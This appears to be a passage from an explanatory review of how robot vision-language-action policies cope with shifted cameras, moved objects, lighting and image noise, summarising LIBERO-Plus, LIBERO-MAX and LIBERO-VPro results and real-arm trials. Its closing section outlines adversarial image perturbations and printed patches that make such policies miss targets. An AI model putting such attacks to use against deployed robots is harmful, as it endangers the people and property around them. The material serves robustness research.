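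Even the smallest camera turn is much larger than the one-pixel shifts used to test classifiers. If an image 224 pixels wide covers 45 degrees, one pixel covers about 0.2 degrees, so a 2-degree turn shifts the image by about 10 pixels and a 10-degree turn by about 50. A policy that had learned to convert image positions directly into positions on a table one metre away would miss by 3.5 cm after the smaller turn and 17.6 cm after the larger one.

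Moving the camera around the scene also reveals hidden surfaces and shifts near and far objects by different amounts in the image, so shift invariance alone does not make a network robust to it.

The table shows success rates for five of the ten models. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence, and π0-fast is a variant of it. "Arm's starting pose" means the arm began with its joints at different angles.

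| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

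Among models with high original scores, changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose usually reduced performance the most, while new backgrounds often had little effect. Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which may be fair for a 2-degree turn but not for moving the camera 75 degrees around the table. Each figure in the camera column averages over small and large changes, so it doesn't show how a policy handles a slight bump to its camera mount. The benchmark's five difficulty levels don't isolate small changes either, because they are based on how often four models succeeded, not on how far anything moved.

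Combined changes also reduce success more than their separate effects would suggest. If a policy kept 60% of its original successes when the camera moved and 80% when the image was noisy, one would expect it to keep 48% (0.6 × 0.8) under both changes. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per pair, and it consistently did worse than multiplying the separate rates would predict.

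Training on varied scenes fixed much of the camera problem. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with similar changes to the scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The training changes came from the same process as the test changes, so the camera result shows only that a policy can learn to tolerate the kinds of camera movement it trains on.

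Without such training, newer policies still have trouble when the camera changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 scores 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.03% on the LIBERO-Plus versions, but only 65.67% when the camera changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy that scores 87.8% overall, 96.2% with a changed starting pose, and 60.9% with a changed camera. Starting pose was one of the two worst changes for the 2025 models. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) drops by 78.8 points to 9.8% when the camera changes. Sensitivity to the starting pose therefore seems easier to remove by design than sensitivity to the camera.

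### Reaching for the familiar location

A policy has to change its motion when the object moves, but not when only the camera moves. The table above combines two kinds of layout change that Fei and colleagues separated. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene had little effect on several models, but moving the target object caused a significant drop in performance.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far an object can move before a policy fails. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. The newer π0.5, a larger model trained on more varied data, still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. If the simulator's unit is the metre, these shifts are 20 and 40 cm, which are large for a tabletop. Zhou and colleagues also saw robot arms reach for the object's old location after small shifts. On the benchmark's own position changes, OpenVLA and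 π0 never succeeded in the "goal" group of tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts.

The paper's headline drop from over 90% to 0% is for the worst combinations of policy and change. Changing colours, textures or wording generally did less harm than changing positions or goals. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* similarly reports that high-scoring policies often behave the same when the meaning of a task changes but fail after trivial changes to the surroundings.

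A policy might fail when an object has moved because it doesn't recognise the object or because it goes to the wrong place. *LIBERO-VPro* separates these explanations by adding a second object to the scene, which either resembles the target or sits where the target usually does.

| Policy | No second object | Same colour as the target | Same shape as the target | In the target's usual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
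| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 92.8% | 88.5% | 4.3% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.0% | 91.8% | 22.3% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 94.5% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 8.0% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 94.0% | 90.8% | 14.5% |

The policies could tell the target from a similar-looking object when the target was in its usual place. When another object was there instead, the gripper touched only that object much more often. Poor recognition is therefore unlikely to explain most of these failures.

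Memorizing object positions can also make a policy look robust. When *LIBERO-VPro* hid the target object from the cameras, the six tested policies still succeeded in 81% to 93% of attempts, presumably because they had memorized where it would be. Hiding the gripper reduced success more than hiding the target or its destination. The policies seem to use the image to track the gripper but rely partly on memory to locate the object.

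### Changes during a task

The tests so far fix the scene before the arm starts to move. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, changed it partway through. They ran each test case as follows:

1. Let the policy attempt the task without interference, and record every motion.
2. Restart from the same state and replay exactly those motions until the gripper comes within 18 cm of the relevant object.
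3. Change one thing in the scene.
4. Let the policy continue, and compare the two outcomes.

Both runs are identical up to the change, so earlier differences in the arm's path can't explain the result. The benchmark has 8,000 of these pairs, 1,000 for each of eight kinds of change. The starting scenes come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, which are harder than the original LIBERO tasks, so even the uninterrupted runs succeed less often than runs on standard LIBERO.

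Zhang and colleagues tested 14 policies. The first two numeric columns in the table give success rates over all 8,000 cases. The other columns give the change in percentage points for particular events.

| Policy | No event | With event | Target moved | Destination moved | Camera shifted | Image noise | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | −32.0 | −21.1 | −17.9 | −20.6 | +0.6 |
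| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | −34.6 | −13.8 | −23.9 | −22.3 | +0.2 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | −43.7 | −35.8 | +0.9 | −27.5 | +0.1 |
| DiT4DiT | 65.1% | 39.4% | −34.7 | −18.6 | −31.5 | −67.9 | −7.6 |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | −52.3 | −52.4 | −55.9 | −30.0 | +0.7 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | −23.9 | −18.6 | −14.7 | −18.5 | −2.3 |

Moving the target caused the largest loss for 11 of the 14 policies. X-VLA lost the most when the camera shifted, while DiT4DiT and Fast-WAM lost the most when noise appeared in the images. Overall losses ranged from 11.0 to 25.7 points. SmolVLA lost the least, but only because it had few successes to lose. The events turned 56.1% of its successes into failures, compared with 20.8% of MolmoAct2's.

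Each event came in two fixed settings, for example with the object moved to different places. For every policy, success rates for at least one event differed by 12 points or more between the two settings, and the largest difference was 36 points. The settings used different test cases, so the size or direction of the change may not be the only cause. Still, a single average for "camera shifted" can hide differences this large.

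Some of these tasks may also have become impossible, which could inflate the losses for moved objects. Automatic checks ensured that the moved objects stayed visible, supported and within the workspace, but Zhang and colleagues hadn't finished the human checks of whether the tasks were still feasible. Impossible tasks are less of a concern for camera shifts, which leave the physical task unchanged.

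### A shifted camera from the start or partway through

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested three policies on the 1,000 camera cases. The camera was either already in its new position when the task began or shifted partway through, as in the main benchmark. For X-VLA, they repeated both conditions with half and a quarter of the original change in the camera's position, direction and field of view.

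| Policy | Size of camera change | Unchanged camera | Changed from the start | Changed partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Quarter | 68.2% | 36.0% | 51.7% |
| X-VLA | Half | 68.2% | 7.0% | 29.1% |
| X-VLA | Full | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | Full | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | Full | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

Even the quarter-size change cut X-VLA's success rate almost in half when it was present from the start. When the change came partway through, the success rate fell by about half as much.

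If feedback corrected the errors a shifted camera causes, one would expect the opposite, because a policy that starts with the changed view has the whole task to correct them. A policy whose view changes partway through has less time left and may still be carrying out motions chosen from the old view.

Feedback can't correct an error that every new image repeats. Suppose a shifted camera makes a bottle appear 3 cm to the left of its true position. A policy that converts image positions directly into places on the table will aim 3 cm to the left after every image, and will correct any deviation from that wrong point. In the equation for how errors grow or shrink in a closed loop, this is a new error *d* that always has the same sign. A policy that compares the gripper with the bottle in the same image could largely avoid the problem, because a small turn of the camera moves both by about the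 same amount.

X-VLA's results fit the first description better. The size of the camera change also affected where its attempts failed. Zhang and colleagues looked at cases that X-VLA solved with the camera unchanged and with the change introduced partway through an attempt, but failed with the change present from the start. With the full change, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object in 74 of 106 such cases. With the quarter change, this happened in only 18 of 189, so most of those failures came after the gripper had got close to the object.

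This helps explain the benefit of a late change, since the arm has already made most of its approach in a familiar view. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. As Zhang and colleagues note, the two conditions also differ in how long the policy sees the changed view, which positions the arm passes through and how many steps remain. One could separate these factors by restarting the policy from the arm's position when the view changed, with the camera already shifted and the full number of steps available.

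Changing the camera partway through can also cause failures that the same change from the start does not. Across the three policies, there were 1,127 cases that a policy solved both with the unchanged camera and with the camera changed from the start. In 84 of them, the policy failed when the camera changed partway through. Leftover motions from the old view can't explain all of these failures, because in 13 of them the policy carried out none after the change.

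Taking in images more often did not solve the problem. On a smaller set of 800 pairs, Zhang and colleagues varied how many motions four policies carried out between images. In all 18 combinations, success with an event remained 11 to 23 percentage points below success without one. With an event, X-VLA succeeded in 10.8% of cases when it took a new image every two motions, compared with 39.2% when it took one every 16. Its success without an event fell too, so the short interval probably disrupted its normal behaviour. The test also shortened the batch of motions X-VLA produced, so its results don't isolate the effect of feedback.

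### Wrist cameras and external cameras

LIBERO-Plus reports results for two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. When the external camera changed, the version with a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. One reason is that Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, so the first version still had one normal image. The wrist camera also moves with the gripper, so its image depends on where the object is relative to the gripper.

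*LIBERO-VPro* tested how much each policy depends on each camera by removing one image or replacing it with an outdated one.

| Policy | Both cameras normal | Only wrist image | Only external image | Wrist image outdated | External image outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 43.2% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 37.2% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 43.3% | 2.2% | 19.7% | 21.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 40.6% | 1.4% | 13.3% | 55.8% |
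| LaWAM | 98.5% | 0.9% | 35.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

Problems with the wrist camera hurt performance more than problems with the external camera for every tested policy except LaWAM, which was one of six. A wrist camera therefore protects most of these policies against a shift of the external camera, but makes them dependent on the wrist image. None of the policies could switch to the other camera when one had problems, even though a person could often do the task from a single image.

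These are extreme changes, since a whole image is missing or out of date. They show which camera a policy relies on, but not how it would respond if someone knocked the wrist camera slightly out of position.

### Tests on a real arm

*LIBERO-VPro* also includes 200 trials on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3 with an external camera and a wrist camera. Two policies each attempted two tasks, ten times per task under each condition. One task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, and the other was only to move an object.

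| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | LaWAM, pick and place | π0.5, move | LaWAM, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| External camera blacked out | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Target hidden from external camera only | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Target moved nearby, another object in its place | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| External image delayed | 20% | 30% | 100% | 40% |

Ten trials are too few to tell a success rate of 0% from one of 10%. LaWAM's drops with the delayed image could also be due to chance, but the other drops are too large for that. The fourth row is the most useful check on the simulations because it repeats, on real hardware, the test in which policies reached for the familiar location. All but one of these 40 attempts failed, the exception being a trial in which π0.5 found the object in its new position.

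The effect of a delayed image depends on the task as well as the policy. With the delay, π0.5 moved the object every time but succeeded in only two of ten attempts at picking it up and placing it, which takes more steps. None of these trials tested a small, measured camera shift, so they don't confirm the results for small shifts.

### Policies that tolerate more

*Screw Attention* (2026) reports that learned policies tolerated pose noise (errors in position and orientation) better than an analytic controller did. An analytic controller calculates its motion from formulas, so an error in the pose it receives can pass straight into the motion. A learned policy may have seen similar errors in training. Comparing the policy only with its own score under perfect conditions would miss this advantage.

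Several of the policies above also tolerate some changes well. HiMem-WAM lost almost nothing when the camera shifted, although it lost 43.7 points when the target moved. New lighting barely affected most of the 14 policies in *LIBERO-MAX*. In *LIBERO-VPro*, objects with distorted shapes lowered success by about 11 to 15 points, much less than when another object took the target's place.

Large policies with varied pretraining often generalise better than small ones. π0.5 tolerated larger displacements than π0, and after the events in *LIBERO-MAX* it succeeded more than four times as often as SmolVLA, which has only about 0.45 billion weights. But size alone is a poor guide:

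| Policy | Reported size | Success after an event |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.3 billion | 65.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 2 billion | 59.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | about 7 billion | 43.2% |
| Light-WAM | 0.44 billion trainable | 37.3% |
| Fast-WAM | about 6 billion | 24.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 15.0% |

Training data may explain part of the difference between π0.5 and Fast-WAM. π0.5 learned from many robots and from web data before its LIBERO training, while Fast-WAM's robot training used only unaltered LIBERO demonstrations. Yet π0 also had broad pretraining and still scored 15.8% with a changed camera in LIBERO-Plus, so varied data from other settings doesn't guarantee tolerance of camera changes. The policies differ in too many ways for these results to separate the effects of size, data and design.

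Some of the lost performance can be recovered without a new policy. Zhang and colleagues added a step that cleans up noisy images before X-VLA receives them. In 300 cases with image noise, this raised the success rate after the noise began from 40.7% to 47.7%, compared with about 67% without noise. Cleaning the image wouldn't help when the target has moved, because that image is already accurate.

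### Adversarial perturbations and patterns in the scene

The changes above were chosen without searching for a particular policy's weak points. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also searched for such weak points and found that VLAs, like image classifiers, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Changes to the camera image that look minor to a person can make an arm miss its target or move in the wrong direction. In simulation, the strongest attacks made some policies fail almost every task.

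Researchers obtained similar effects by placing a small printed pattern in the camera's view. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025) tested such patterns in simulation and with a physical setup. Unlike Huang and colleagues' attack on Atari policies, this attack doesn't require access to the numbers inside the program. The pattern can also stay in view from one image to the next, so new images don't necessarily help the policy recover.

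A lower success rate under attack doesn't mean that printed patterns are a greater practical danger than a displaced camera, because these attacks are designed to find the worst case, while the LIBERO benchmarks mostly report averages. A camera can also slip out of position by itself, whereas someone has to design and place a pattern.
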